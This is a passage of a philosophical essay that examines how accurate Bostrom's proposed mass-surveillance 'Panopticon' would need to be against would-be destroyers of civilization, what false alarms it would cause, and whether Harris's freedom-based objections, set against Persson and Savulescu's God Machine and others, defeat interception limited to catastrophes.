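The hardest case is a weapon with which one person could destroy civilization. Suppose 8,000 people each try once to use it, and the attempts are independent. Civilization survives only if the system stops all 8,000. If it stops each attempt with probability *p*, the chance of survival is *p*<sup>8,000</sup>.

A system that intercepts 99.9 per cent of attempts would let through eight on average, and its chance of stopping them all would be about 1 in 3,000. Civilization's chance of survival rises to 45 per cent if the system intercepts 99.99 per cent of attempts, and to 92 per cent if it intercepts 99.999 per cent. For a 99 per cent chance of survival, the system could miss no more than about one attempt in 800,000.

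Even these figures depend on the assumption that the danger ends once the 8,000 have tried. If people remained dangerous for 50 years on average, about 160 of them would be replaced by new ones each year. There would then be 24,000 attempts over a century, and if the system stopped 99.999 per cent of them, civilization would have a 79 per cent chance of surviving the century.

The system could be much less accurate if fewer people tried to cause a catastrophe. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay critical of Bostrom's argument, argues that not many people want to cause a global one. If only 80 people made a serious attempt, intercepting 99.9 per cent of attempts would give a 92 per cent chance of survival. With 8,000 attempts, the same chance would require intercepting 99.999 per cent. Each tenfold fall in the number of attempts allows the system to miss ten times as large a share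 of them for the same chance of survival.

The system can also be less accurate if no single successful attack would devastate civilization. Bostrom distinguishes a world in which each attacker can destroy a city from the "even harder challenge" in which one person can destroy the world. If a weapon killed a million people per use, intercepting a little over 85 per cent of 8,000 attempts would probably keep successful attacks below the 1,200 needed for civilizational devastation. Stopping 90 per cent would still leave 800 million dead, which is below Bostrom's threshold but more than any war has killed.

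The table gives the chance of avoiding devastation in three cases. The last column assumes that each successful attempt kills a hundred million people, so causing devastation takes 12 such attempts.

| Share of attempts intercepted | 8,000 attempts, one success is fatal | 80 attempts, one success is fatal | 8,000 attempts, 12 successes are fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | practically none | 45% | practically none |
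| 99.9% | 0.03% | 92% | 89% |
| 99.99% | 45% | 99.2% | almost certain |
| 99.999% | 92% | 99.9% | almost certain |

A system that stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts is nearly worthless in one case and fairly effective in the other two. A government could not know in advance which case it faced.

Reaching 99.99 per cent is hard because every step of an interception must succeed. The tag must record the preparations, the software must flag them, the officer must take them seriously, and the police must arrive in time. If each step works 99.9 per cent of the time, all four work together 99.6 per cent of the time, and 32 of the 8,000 get through. Bostrom's panel of 100 citizens, with its 99.8 per cent success rate, would on its own miss about 19 real plots.

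Failures may not be independent, however, and this can help. Imagine a system that has a 1 per cent chance of containing a flaw that lets every plotter through, and otherwise works perfectly. On average it misses 1 per cent of attempts. If those misses were scattered at random among 8,000 plotters, civilization would almost certainly not survive. Because they would all occur together, it has a 99 per cent chance of surviving. But plotters look for flaws. If one discovers that a scarf over the lens or a recorded feed defeats the software, and tells others, they can repeat a failure that would otherwise have been rare.

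### How many innocent people could it stop?

One way to miss fewer plotters is to lower the threshold at which the software flags people, but this also produces more false alarms, in which it flags someone who was not planning a catastrophe. If it flags 0.1 per cent of innocent people in a year, that is 8 million people. Even if it also catches all 8,000 plotters, only about 1 in 1,000 of the people it flags is a plotter. Plotters are so rare that almost everyone flagged is innocent, even though the software is right about 99.9 per cent of innocent people.

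Bringing the ratio down to 100 to 1 would require a false alarm rate of 0.01 per cent a year, or 800,000 people wrongly flagged. The system would be judging everyone continuously, and if it made one independent judgement about each person every minute, it could raise only one false alarm in about five billion judgements.

In the easy nukes scenario, Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few great cities, there would be strong public support for jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter, if that would prevent another attack. He is predicting what frightened people would accept, which does not show that they would be right. This ratio is consistent with his suggestion that states might imprison anyone with more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting such an attack, since one plotter among 101 prisoners is about 1 per cent.

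At a false alarm rate of 0.01 per cent a year, someone who lived under the system for 80 years would have a 0.8 per cent chance of going to prison for a plot that never existed. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance would be nearly 8 per cent. Public support seems unlikely to last at the higher rate, particularly if the system worked and the attacks stopped.

If very few people want to destroy the world, as a defender of the Panopticon might point out, misses are less dangerous but false alarms are harder to justify. With 80 plotters in the world instead of 8,000, a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would mean 100,000 innocent people flagged for each plotter. To keep the ratio at 100 to 1, the system could flag only 8,000 innocent people a year, or one in a million.

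The system could tolerate far more false alarms if a flag led only to a question. Eight million five-minute conversations a year would occupy about 370 officers, and the average person would be questioned once in a thousand years. With about 37,000 officers, the authorities could question 10 per cent of humanity every year, which would let them set the software to react to fainter signs and miss fewer plotters. If the officers' questions cleared 99.9 per cent of these 800 million innocent people, only 800,000 would face an inspector or a drone.

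Questioning people who trigger an alarm is probably the best answer to false alarms, and Bostrom's ladder of responses already includes it. It works only if the questions almost never clear the guilty or implicate the innocent. A plotter will have prepared a story, and if one in a thousand tells it well enough, eight of the 8,000 plotters go free. A plotter who is questioned also learns that the authorities have noticed something, and he may decide to act at once. Officers could respond by watching him more closely if his weapon is slow, but if it is fast, they would have to choose between questioning him and stopping him by force. If they chose force, every false alarm would mean using it against someone innocent.

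### What mass screening has found so far

The United States has tried collecting records on nearly everyone to find terrorists, though no government has tried anything as intrusive as the Panopticon. After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA) began gathering the records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. The records listed the numbers involved and the date, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. An analyst could start a search from a number only after one of 22 officials had found reasonable grounds to connect it with terrorism. The search then took in every number in contact with the first, every number in contact with those, and the contacts of that second group. If each number had 100 contacts, these three steps could reach a million numbers.

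The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) found that the programme had "shown minimal value in safeguarding the nation from terrorism". The board, an independent agency with members from both parties, had access to classified briefings and documents. It could not identify one case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. It also knew of no case in which they had directly helped to discover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack.

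In seven years, the NSA's phone records programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect. He was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway. Otherwise, the records had mostly provided extra leads about people investigators already knew, largely duplicating the FBI's work, or had shown that a foreign plot had no connection to the United States. The ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective* reports that two of the five members disagreed with the report's conclusions.

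Later in 2014, the same board judged a different programme much more favourably. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the government collects the contents of calls and emails, but only by targeting foreigners outside the country. E Pluribus Unum's *PCLOB issues report on U.S. government surveillance under Section 702 of FISA* says the board found the programme a strong, effective tool against terrorism. The two programmes differed both in whom they watched and in what they collected, so either difference could explain why the board rated this one more highly. It targeted selected people rather than everyone, and the contents of a message may reveal a plot that a list of telephone numbers cannot.

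For the same reason, the failure of the telephone programme is only modest evidence against the Panopticon. The programme's searches began with a suspicious number, so it was never designed to find a lone plotter with no known contacts, whereas the tags would show the plotter's preparations. The failure does undermine the assumption that a government with everyone's records will find the few dangerous people among them.

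Systems that watch behaviour directly have a mixed record too. China had face recognition and number-plate scanning from the mid-2010s, but a string of violent attacks led its public security minister to issue a directive in 2024, and the new AI cameras followed. The political scientist Minxin Pei told reporters that the attacks had exposed the older network as reactive and bad at guessing the intentions of people who were not already on a watch list, The Decoder reports. In American schools, AI weapon detectors have identified notebooks as weapons and missed real weapons. According to 404 Media, it is unclear whether this and other monitoring of pupils has made schools any safer. Both examples mostly concern older or simpler technology than the models of 2026, so they probably understate what a new system could do.

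Even if a new system were good enough, proving it would be difficult. To be 95 per cent confident that it missed fewer than one attempt in 10,000, evaluators would have to see it stop about 30,000 attempts in a row, nearly four times the number of people in Bostrom's residual. They could hire people to stage fake plots, but these tests would cover only the weapons and tricks that the testers had thought of.

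## What is lost when wrongdoing is made impossible?

A surveillance system that stopped every attempt at mass murder would make the crime impossible to commit, which supporters would call its purpose. Harris objects that something valuable would be lost along with the crimes. He combines several claims about what that is, and some apply to interception better than others.

### Virtue, autonomy and survival

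"There is no virtue in doing what you must," Harris writes. He locates freedom in the gap between knowing what is good and doing it. A man may know that he ought to keep a promise and still break it, because his will is weak or he has other things on his mind. If people could only do what they knew to be good, they would not be choosing it, and he thinks virtue requires that choice.

This is plausible for single acts. A cashier who handles money alone all day and takes none of it is acting honestly. If the shop replaces her till with a sealed machine, we can't learn anything about her from the fact that she doesn't steal from it. But she is no less honest than before, and she would still leave the money alone if the old till came back. She has lost occasions to exercise a virtue, which is a smaller loss than losing the virtue itself.

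Pugh suggests an Aristotelian reading of Harris on which the smaller loss still matters. Aristotle thought the best human life consists in acting virtuously, not just having a good character. But he also thought that acting well requires resources such as friends and wealth, and Pugh points out that other people's crimes can take these away. Stopping the worst criminals might therefore protect their would-be victims' chance of living well.

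Harris's claim about autonomy does not depend on anyone deserving praise. When Persson and Savulescu took him to be discussing praiseworthiness, he replied that his subject was liberty. He illustrates this liberty with a scene from Golding's *Free Fall*, in which a small boy in a park realises that he can take any of the paths leading away from a fountain. Harris holds that autonomy requires both the possibility of falling into wrongdoing and the freedom to choose to fall. He says that even Milton's God could not have made falling impossible and still left people free.

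Being unable to do wrong is different from being unlikely to. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, argue that people who always try to do what they think right are not necessarily less free than people who sometimes fail. Diéguez and Véliz, in *Would Moral Enhancement Limit Freedom?*, give the example of homicide, which has become much rarer in Europe over the centuries as education, living standards and laws improved. It would be absurd to say that this made Europeans less autonomous. Harris could agree, since he favours moral education. Modern Europeans can still commit murder but few want to, whereas interception removes the ability to do wrong and leaves the wish.

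Harris's third claim is that he "would not wish to sacrifice freedom for survival", though he admits that he might lack the courage if the time came. He was responding to the end of a 2008 paper by Persson and Savulescu, which borrows the "Deplorable Word" from C. S. Lewis's children's stories. Whoever speaks the word kills everyone else in the world. Persson and Savulescu warned that nanotechnology or biotechnology might soon provide something like it, and that the only solution might be to engineer people so that they could never say the word or would never want to. Harris found this chilling. Interception would be another solution. People could want to say the word and begin to say it, but somebody would silence them before they finished.

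A person can reasonably risk his own life for freedom, and many people have. But a man who released a disease could kill a billion people who had never agreed to the risk, and they would lose all their freedom along with their lives. Harris's preference is easier to share when the catastrophe is only a possibility. Someone might accept a small risk of disaster to live in a free society, much as people accept road deaths so that they can drive, and still want the police to stop a man who was about to release the disease. Harris does not say how large a risk he would accept.

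In his book *How to be Good* (2016), Harris added that a machine which prevented wrongdoing would also prevent people from learning from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu answer that people could still learn from smaller wrongs, and that some lessons aren't worth the harm they require. They quote Dostoevsky's Ivan Karamazov, who describes a couple who systematically abused their little daughter and asks why anyone should have to know good and evil if it takes such suffering. Their answer is particularly strong for mass murder, because the lesson comes after the deaths and the murderer may be among the dead. A failed attempt could teach him something with much less harm, since a man arrested on his way to poison a reservoir will have years to think about what he nearly did.

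### The God Machine

In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, Savulescu and Persson (2012) answer Harris with a thought experiment. Their God Machine reads minds and can alter any mental state within nanoseconds. It prevents decisions to commit grave wrongs but ignores lesser ones such as petty theft. If someone has just decided to commit murder, the machine makes him change his mind or forget the idea, without his noticing. They do not expect anyone to build it soon, if ever, and they don't count it as a moral enhancement, because it doesn't improve people's motives. They ask whether the horror most people feel at the thought of such a machine has any rational basis.

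Their argument builds on a case that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. Jones decides to shoot Smith. Black also wants Smith dead, and has secretly arranged to take control of Jones if he hesitates. Jones doesn't hesitate, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided shooting Smith, but he seems just as guilty as if Black had never existed.

Persson and Savulescu apply the same reasoning to good behaviour. They imagine a "freaky mechanism" in a woman's brain that would force her to decide rightly if she were about to decide wrongly. In their example, she decides rightly for her own reasons, so the mechanism stays idle. They think she deserves as much praise as anyone who makes the same decision for the same reasons, because the mechanism played no part. The God Machine extends this mechanism to everyone.

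If they are right, Harris's remark about "doing what you must" is true only when the mechanism actually forces a woman to decide rightly, in which case she earns no credit for her decision. If she never needs forcing, she may earn full credit even though she had no alternative.

Harris compared her to the man in John Locke's famous example, who stays in a room without knowing that the door is locked. He stays willingly because he is enjoying the conversation, but he is not free to leave. Persson and Savulescu agree that he can't leave, but insist that he stays freely. In their version, he doesn't know whether the door is locked and could check, but he doesn't bother because he wants to stay anyway. They find it peculiar to say that whether he stays freely depends on a lock he has freely chosen not to test.

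Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, replied with cases in which people lose an option they never try to use. In one, the authorities secretly cancel your passport. You never travel, so no border guard turns you back, but the freedom you valued has become an illusion. Harris thinks it would be odd to say that this did you no harm. In another, seriously ill people hoard painkillers so that they have a lethal dose if they ever need one. The God Machine swaps the pills for sugar, and the patients die without ever trying to take them, wrongly believing that they could decide the time and manner of their own deaths. In a third, the machine erases Harris's ability to speak Italian while he sleeps, and he dies before he has any occasion to use it.

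Both sides can be right, because the idle mechanism concerns whether people deserve credit for a decision, while Harris's cases concern what they are able to do. If the authorities secretly cancel a woman's passport and she then gives up a trip abroad to nurse her father, she deserves praise for staying, even though she has lost the freedom to travel. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Enharrisment*, concede that the God Machine undermines freedom but argue that it might still be justified, because freedom has to be balanced against other values such as well-being.

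But Harris's cases all involve options that a decent person might want. Suppose a woman is hoarding painkillers to kill her husband, and a suspicious neighbour swaps them for sugar. She has lost an ability just as the patients did, but it is hard to see what she could complain about. The cases show that losing an unused option can reduce someone's freedom, but not that the loss matters much when the option is murder. Persson and Savulescu call the possible value of that freedom "vanishingly small" compared with the harm to the victims. Pugh reports that Harris recognises the conflict and still gives liberty priority.

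### Changing a decision or blocking its success

The passport and painkiller cases are closer to the High-tech Panopticon than to the God Machine. The traveller can still decide to go, pack a suitcase and get as far as the border. The patient can decide to die and swallow the pills. In both cases the interference happens outside the person's mind and prevents only success. The lost Italian case is closer to the God Machine because it changes the mind itself.

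The table shows which of the four freedoms a man who wants to poison a city's water would have under each arrangement, assuming the arrangement covers his crime.

| Arrangement | Permission | Ability to choose | Ability to attempt | Ability to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law and punishment | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| God Machine | No | No | No | No |
| Panopticon that occasionally fails | No | Yes | Yes, until officers step in | Very rarely |
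| Panopticon that everyone knows never fails | No | Doubtful | Only as a gesture | No |

The God Machine removes the last three freedoms together because it acts on the first of them, the decision. The panopticon doesn't change the poisoner's decision, and he knows that somebody has stopped him. He can protest, defend himself in court, and go on believing that he was right. Under the God Machine, he wouldn't know that anyone had interfered, so he would see no reason to protest.

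Public knowledge also affects the two systems differently. The woman with the idle mechanism doesn't know it is there. Young (2020), in *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment*, argues that once people know about the God Machine, they no longer seem able to give themselves or others proper credit for not committing murder. Normally, he says, refraining from murder deserves praise because people know they could do otherwise. People under the panopticon would also know about it, since they would all be wearing its cameras. But as long as it sometimes failed, they would know they could try to commit murder and occasionally succeed. Young's objection therefore applies much less to a fallible panopticon than to the God Machine.

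Whether the panopticon takes away the freedom Harris cares about depends on how one reads him. Pugh reads Harris as holding that autonomy requires freedom of action as well as freedom of choice. Harris has written that agents are essentially actors, and that making decisions is "morally and practically barren" without the power to act on them. On this reading, the panopticon reduces the poisoner's autonomy, because the city's water stays clean whatever he decides.

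His decision still affects what happens to him, since he will be jailed if he sets out for the reservoir. Pugh mentions a less demanding view of responsibility, on which people need only control whether what they do is their own doing or the result of outside intervention. The poisoner has that control under the panopticon, because he can either stay at home of his own accord or set out and have officers drag him away from the reservoir.

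Diéguez and Véliz read Harris's original objection as a defence of free will. They set aside freedom of action, which means the absence of external obstacles, because they don't see how a moral enhancement could be such an obstacle. An officer standing in front of a reservoir is plainly an external obstacle, so the panopticon can restrict freedom of action. But on their reading, it doesn't restrict the freedom Harris was defending unless it also affects what people can choose.

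They also note that Harris later came to object mainly that drugs which alter people's motives bypass their reasoning, making them less able to work out what would be best. This objection doesn't apply to the panopticon, which leaves the poisoner's reasoning unchanged. Harris's case against interception therefore has to rest mainly on his earlier claims, and on the reading of autonomy that includes the power to succeed.

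If everyone knew that the panopticon was infallible, it might limit what people can choose to do as well as what they can succeed in doing. But Pugh argues that limits of this kind do not normally make people's choices unfree. Someone who knows that she can't fly still chooses freely between the stairs and the lift. In the same way, the poisoner would have one fewer option but could reason about the others as well as before.

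A panopticon that stopped almost every attempt would have a different effect from one that stopped them all. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeded, a man who didn't mind dying or going to prison might think it worth trying, just as people buy lottery tickets at far worse odds. He would then still have the power to choose, although he is the kind of person the panopticon exists to stop. Harris himself says that nobody can *ensure* safety, because every human intervention is liable to fail. If so, no real panopticon could be infallible, and it could take the choice away only from people who mistakenly believed it was.

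### The passenger on Flight 253

Harris does not object to stopping a murderer in the act. In December 2009 Umar Abdul Mutallab tried to set off a bomb strapped to his leg on Flight 253, which was approaching Detroit with 290 people on board. Jasper Schuringa, a Dutch film director, saw smoke coming from a seat and jumped on him. Schuringa and the cabin crew then dragged Abdul Mutallab to the front of the plane and held him there until the plane landed. Harris calls Schuringa an international hero who probably saved everyone on board.

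Harris also discusses a person about to destroy the world with a doomsday machine. He writes that a good consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their results, could save the world by killing that person the moment before, "or at any time before that". He was disputing Persson and Savulescu's claim that harming people is easier than helping them, so this is not a worked-out theory of prevention. But he expresses no regret in either case that the attacker loses the freedom to succeed.

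A defender of Harris could reply that Schuringa was a lucky bystander. Until Schuringa intervened, Mutallab had a real chance of killing everyone on the plane. The millions of passengers who board planes without bombs could also have chosen otherwise, so their restraint is their own. A system that stopped nearly every attacker would remove that choice from everyone in advance, and on this view it therefore differs in kind from a brave passenger.

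We can test the reply by imagining a passenger as alert as Schuringa on one flight in ten, then on half of all flights, then on every flight. Each of these passengers does what he did and saves lives in the same way. It would be strange to ask some of them not to intervene so that bombing a plane remained possible.

But acts that are each acceptable can add up to something worse. If one country refuses to admit a traveller, he can go to another, but if every country refuses, he is trapped at home. Closing every route to murder, unlike closing just one, also removes the alternative that Harris thinks virtue and autonomy require. The cases differ, however, because the traveller had good reason to want what he lost. Murder also stays possible only if some attempts have a chance of success, and other people would die when those attempts succeeded.

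Harris also does not say how likely success must be for someone to have the freedom to fall. If any chance is enough, a panopticon that stops all but one attempt in 10,000 leaves the freedom intact. If the chance has to be substantial, ordinary security already takes the freedom away. Harris mentions the shoe bomber, another attacker whom passengers and crew overpowered, and the airport checks at which people have had to take off their shoes. Those checks are systematic, and the authorities would make them perfect if they could. Few people would say that perfect checks would make it less virtuous to board a plane without a bomb.

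Pugh sees a general difficulty for objections based on freedom. The freedom has to be valuable enough to outweigh the harm to victims, but not so valuable that it rules out practices most people accept. Prison, for example, takes away a convict's freedom to commit most crimes along with nearly all his other freedoms. Some preventive detention schemes go further and keep holding people after their sentences end, only because they seem likely to offend again. Interception takes away less freedom than detention, since a potential criminal can go where he likes until he begins to prepare a crime. So only someone who also rejects preventive detention can consistently reject interception on the ground that it limits the freedom to do wrong.

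Harris's defender has a better argument, based on timing. Schuringa acted after Mutallab had tried to set off the bomb, when Mutallab had no decision left to reconsider. With the panopticon, officers would often have to act much earlier, while a plotter was still gathering materials. Some plotters would have abandoned the plan if left alone, and an early arrest takes away their chance to do so. A man arrested while buying poison never finds out whether he would have turned back. Milton's God made man able to stand as well as free to fall, and Harris values the freedom to change one's path as well as to choose it.

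Bostrom's warnings would restore part of a plotter's chance to turn back. If he hears an officer's voice from the tag around his neck, he can still put the materials down, though he may do so only because he knows he has been caught. If his weapon worked too quickly for a warning, officers would have to stop him before anyone, even the plotter, could know whether he would have gone through with it.

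## Does stopping only catastrophes answer the objection?

Harris objects to making wrongdoing impossible, but a system with a catastrophe-only limit would leave almost all wrongdoing possible. A supporter of the limit could put the reply to Harris as an argument:

1. Whatever is valuable in the freedom to do wrong, people can get it from the wide range of wrongs that remain open to them.
2. Acts of civilizational devastation are a tiny part of that range.
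3. Nobody has a right to commit such acts.
4. The harm that the system would prevent outweighs the little freedom that people would lose.
5. Therefore, a system that stops only such acts escapes Harris's objection.

Persson and Savulescu use similar premises to defend the God Machine. They hold that interfering with people's freedom is bad in itself, so the machine may do it only to prevent something worse, such as a murder or a rape. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is far higher than a single murder or rape, which seems to make the argument much stronger.

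### Where the line falls

The God Machine blocks murder, torture and rape, but leaves petty theft and tax evasion alone. Persson and Savulescu imagine an elected assembly that reviews the machine's rules for borderline cases. If people often committed a borderline wrong, the case for blocking it would grow stronger. Some acts, including killing and torturing innocent people who have not consented, would stay permanently on a blacklist, and others on a white list. If assembly members were about to remove an act from either list, the machine would change their minds too. Persson and Savulescu defend this limit on democracy by pointing to Hitler's rise to power in 1933.

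In their 2011 reply to Harris, Persson and Savulescu also describe a much greater harm than murder, "Ultimate Harm", which is an act that makes worthwhile life on this planet impossible for ever. Preventing only Ultimate Harm would be an even narrower limit than Bostrom's. A disease that killed two billion people would count as civilizational devastation, but not as Ultimate Harm if the survivors and their descendants could still live well.

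The table shows which acts each limit would leave open.

| Act | God Machine | Bostrom's threshold | Ultimate Harm only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to a friend or evading tax | Open | Open | Open |
| Murdering one person | Blocked | Open | Open |
| Poisoning a city of a million people | Blocked | Open | Open |
| Releasing a disease that kills two billion | Blocked | Blocked | Open |
| Ending all worthwhile life on Earth | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

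"Open" means only that this system would not step in. Murder would still be a crime, detectives would still investigate it, and a bystander could still pull the attacker away from his victim.

The first two limits are far apart. The range from one death to the deaths of all eight billion people spans about 9.9 powers of ten. The God Machine blocks deliberate killing across that whole range, while a system using Bostrom's threshold blocks only the top 0.8 of a power of ten, from 1.2 billion deaths upwards. Under a strict reading of his threshold, the system would not even block a plot to start another war as deadly as the Second World War, which killed roughly 3 per cent of humanity.

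Officials might read the limit more loosely, to include separate attacks that would together be devastating. Even then, it would cover nothing that most people will ever be tempted to do.

### Are the remaining wrongs enough?

Philosophers of religion have long argued about how much wrongdoing someone with the power to stop it should allow. Richard Swinburne, who defends belief in God, holds that people can have deep responsibility for one another only if they can do one another serious harm. In *Is There a God?* (1996), he imagines a father who asks his elder son to look after the younger one, but adds that he will watch the elder son's every move and step in as soon as he does anything wrong. The elder son could fairly complain that his father has not really shared the job with him. Swinburne thinks a God who intervened like this would give people very little.

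The story resembles the High-tech Panopticon, except that the father steps in at the first mistake. A closer parallel would be a father who let the elder son bully, neglect and lie to his brother, and stepped in only if the son was about to burn down the town. That boy would have more responsibility than most parents would give him. Swinburne also accepts that a good God would put some limit on the suffering people can cause. He treats death as one such limit, because it ends a victim's suffering in this life. If some limit is compatible with deep responsibility, then a limit set at a billion deaths surely is.

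Ordinary life also involves a great deal of responsibility. Persson and Savulescu point out that most of their readers could drive a car into a crowd any day, and that hundreds of lives depend on pilots, doctors and chefs at work. None of these people can devastate civilization, but it would be odd to call a surgeon's responsibility for her patient shallow for that reason.

People would also lose little of their power to do good. Persson and Savulescu argue that it is much easier to harm than to benefit, because a life depends on countless conditions and removing any one of them can end it. They compare this to a house of cards, which falls if one card is removed. Nobody can guarantee that a civilization survives, even though one person might destroy it, so taking away the power to destroy it doesn't take away an equally large power to help. They estimate that most people in rich countries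 could still save about 1,350 lives each by giving to the most effective aid agencies.

Stopping only catastrophes would still make some valuable choices less important. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, saw a satellite warning of incoming American missiles and reported it as a false alarm. People admire him because a wrong decision might have led to nuclear war. If a reliable system had been able to stop any launch, he could have shown the same judgement, but much less would have depended on it. This is a real loss, but no sensible government would keep the world in danger to preserve the importance of such choices.

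The philosopher James Sterba reaches the opposite conclusion to Swinburne about what a good God would do. In *Is a Good God Logically Possible?* (2019), he compares God to a just and powerful state. Such a state doesn't try to prevent every minor wrong, but it prevents the worst ones when it can, because the freedoms victims would lose matter more than the freedom their attackers want. Sterba thinks a good God would likewise let wrongdoers form their plans and start to carry them out, but would block the most horrific consequences, leaving people free to commit lesser wrongs and learn from them. Since such horrors happen, he concludes that no such God exists.

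Sterba's God would intercept wrongful acts, though at a threshold closer to Persson and Savulescu's than to Bostrom's. But an all-knowing God could wait until the last instant without ever stopping the wrong person. Human officers would have to act earlier and on less evidence, often while the suspect's actions were still harmless in themselves.

Swinburne's argument is also limited as an objection to surveillance because, even if God has good reason not to stop murderers, it doesn't follow that people should stand back too. Swinburne thinks that God, as the creator of human beings, has rights over them that they don't have over one another. He also thinks God gives people responsibility for each other, and a police officer who stops a mass murderer is exercising that responsibility. Douglas makes a related point about the free-will defence in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*,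 where he argues that someone who sees one person about to murder another should intervene, even though this restricts the would-be murderer's freedom to do evil.

Michael Hauskeller's reason for keeping the power to do evil doesn't depend on how many wrongs people are still free to commit. He calls his question the "Little Alex problem", after Alex in *A Clockwork Orange*. The novel's chaplain wonders whether a man who chooses the bad may be in some way better than one who has the good imposed on him. As Pugh explains, Hauskeller worries about people engineering how others think and feel. Borrowing from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, he fears that people would then stop seeing one another as free and morally equal, and would become means to the end of morality.

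Limiting intervention to catastrophes would not answer Hauskeller's objection if the system worked by altering minds. A state that altered the minds of only the most dangerous people, and only to remove their wish to destroy civilization, would still be engineering them. Interception largely avoids his objection because it leaves thoughts and feelings alone. Pugh also describes Habermas's contrast between a change that one person imposes on another and one that they reach by reasoning together, as a therapist and patient do. The panopticon's officers fall somewhere in between, because they start by asking the wearer for an explanation, which is a kind of conversation, but only they can send a drone.

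John Danaher disputes Hauskeller's assumption that the freedom to do evil is good in itself. In *Moral Enhancement and Moral Freedom* (2018), he suggests that moral freedom is more like a catalyst, which changes the value of other things. A gift is better if the giver could have kept the money, and a killing is worse if the killer could have held back. On this view, freedom is valuable where people mostly use it well. In everyday life, it adds value to billions of kind and honest acts. The freedom to commit mass killing adds a little value to the restraint of people who were never tempted, and it makes any mass killing that does happen even worse. If Danaher is right, premise 1 is well supported, because nearly all the good of freedom comes from choices that the limit leaves open.

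### Can a tiny part matter a great deal?

Premise 2 is obviously true if it is only about the number of acts, but people don't measure freedom by counting acts. In *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty* (1979), the philosopher Charles Taylor compared Britain with communist Albania, which had banned religion. Albania probably had far fewer traffic lights per head than London, so its residents may have met fewer restrictions in an ordinary day. But people wouldn't call Albania the freer country, because worship matters much more to them than driving through a junction without stopping.

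Supporters of a catastrophe-only limit must therefore show that the blocked acts are unimportant as well as few. This is easy to show for most people, because losing the ability to kill a billion people would not affect any plan they have made. It is harder to show for members of the apocalyptic residual. A man who believes that humanity is a plague on the planet may see destroying it as the purpose of his life, as a religious believer may see worship. If the importance of a freedom depended only on how much someone wanted to use it, the limit would take a more important freedom from him than traffic rules take from anyone.

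An unused power can also be important as a safeguard. Harris quotes Cassius in Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, who says that he can always escape tyranny by killing himself. Cassius may never use this power, but having it lets him feel that nobody can wholly own him. Someone might value a doomsday weapon in the same way, because no tyrant would dare to touch its owner. But Cassius would kill only himself, whereas the weapon's owner would be threatening to kill everyone else. Someone could also use such a weapon to become a tyrant.

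Both people would lose something that matters to them. A supporter of the limit can dismiss this loss only by arguing that they were never entitled to the power, so premise 2 depends on premise 3.

### The right to do wrong

Jeremy Waldron argued in *A Right to Do Wrong* (1981) that people often have a right to do wrong. One of his examples is a man who wins a lottery, spends the money on champagne and racehorses, and refuses to give any to a desperately deserving charity. Another is someone who joins a racist political party. Both may be acting wrongly, and others may criticise them or try to change their minds, but it would be wrong to force them to stop.

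Waldron thinks that rights would be worth little if they didn't protect wrong choices. Rights protect people's choices in the parts of life that matter most to them, such as politics, friendships and property. If people had a right to make only the morally correct choice, or to choose only between things that didn't matter, they would not be running their own lives.

Mass killing falls outside any such right. On Waldron's account, if a man has a right to do something, it is wrong for other people to stop him. If he had a right to release a lethal disease, even the people it was about to kill would wrong him by trying to take it from him, which is absurd. His victims' right to live rules out any right of his to kill them. The lottery winner is different, because the charity has no right to his money, however much it deserves it. Persson and Savulescu likewise write that a right to autonomy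 doesn't include a right to commit atrocities.

So premise 3 is true. A catastrophe-only limit would protect the choices in all of Waldron's examples. A government using the system could not stop the racist from joining his party or make the lottery winner give to charity.

The fact that nobody has a right to commit a catastrophic act isn't enough to justify intercepting it. Nobody has a right to murder one person or steal a bicycle either, so the same reasoning would justify intercepting almost every crime, and there would be no reason to stop only catastrophes. The lack of a right to do something also doesn't entitle other people to use every possible means of preventing it. A man has no right to beat his wife, but the police may not search every home each night to make sure no husband is doing so.

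The premise doesn't directly contradict Harris, either. He defends the *ability* to do wrong, and people can benefit from an ability they have no right to use. A recovering gambler has no right to bet his children's dinner money, but he may still gain something from walking past the betting shop with the money in his pocket.

### Freedom against survival

Judging whether to block catastrophic acts means weighing the freedom people would lose against the harm this would prevent. Writers on moral enhancement have given this comparison less attention than the question of whether freedom is at risk at all. *The Ethical Desirability of Moral Bioenhancement*, a review of 85 publications, lists 26 key articles on the threat to freedom but only 11 on whether the benefits would justify the loss.

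Harris puts freedom ahead of survival, calling it "certainly as precious, perhaps more precious than life". Pugh remarks that this could look like making a fetish of liberty. But on Pugh's Aristotelian reading of Harris, interception deprives everyone of a chance to act virtuously, including people who would never consider hurting anyone. To save 1.2 billion lives, eight billion people would each lose only the chance to show virtue by not destroying civilization, and would still have countless other chances every day.

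The simplest reply to Harris is that the dead have no freedom. If Harris wants people to have as much freedom as possible, he has to weigh the option to commit a catastrophic act, which hardly anyone would use, against every option that the 1.2 billion people killed would lose. The survivors would probably lose freedom too, as they do in Bostrom's story about easy nukes.

Harris could reply that freedom is not something to add up. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick treats rights as constraints on how people may treat one another, so it is wrong to violate one person's rights even to prevent several similar violations by others. But these constraints protect only what someone has a right to, and a mass murderer has no right to kill. They would protect an innocent man from a violent arrest, or perhaps from being filmed in his kitchen. Harris could therefore use Nozick's approach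 to object to how the system treats innocent people, but not to its stopping the murderer.

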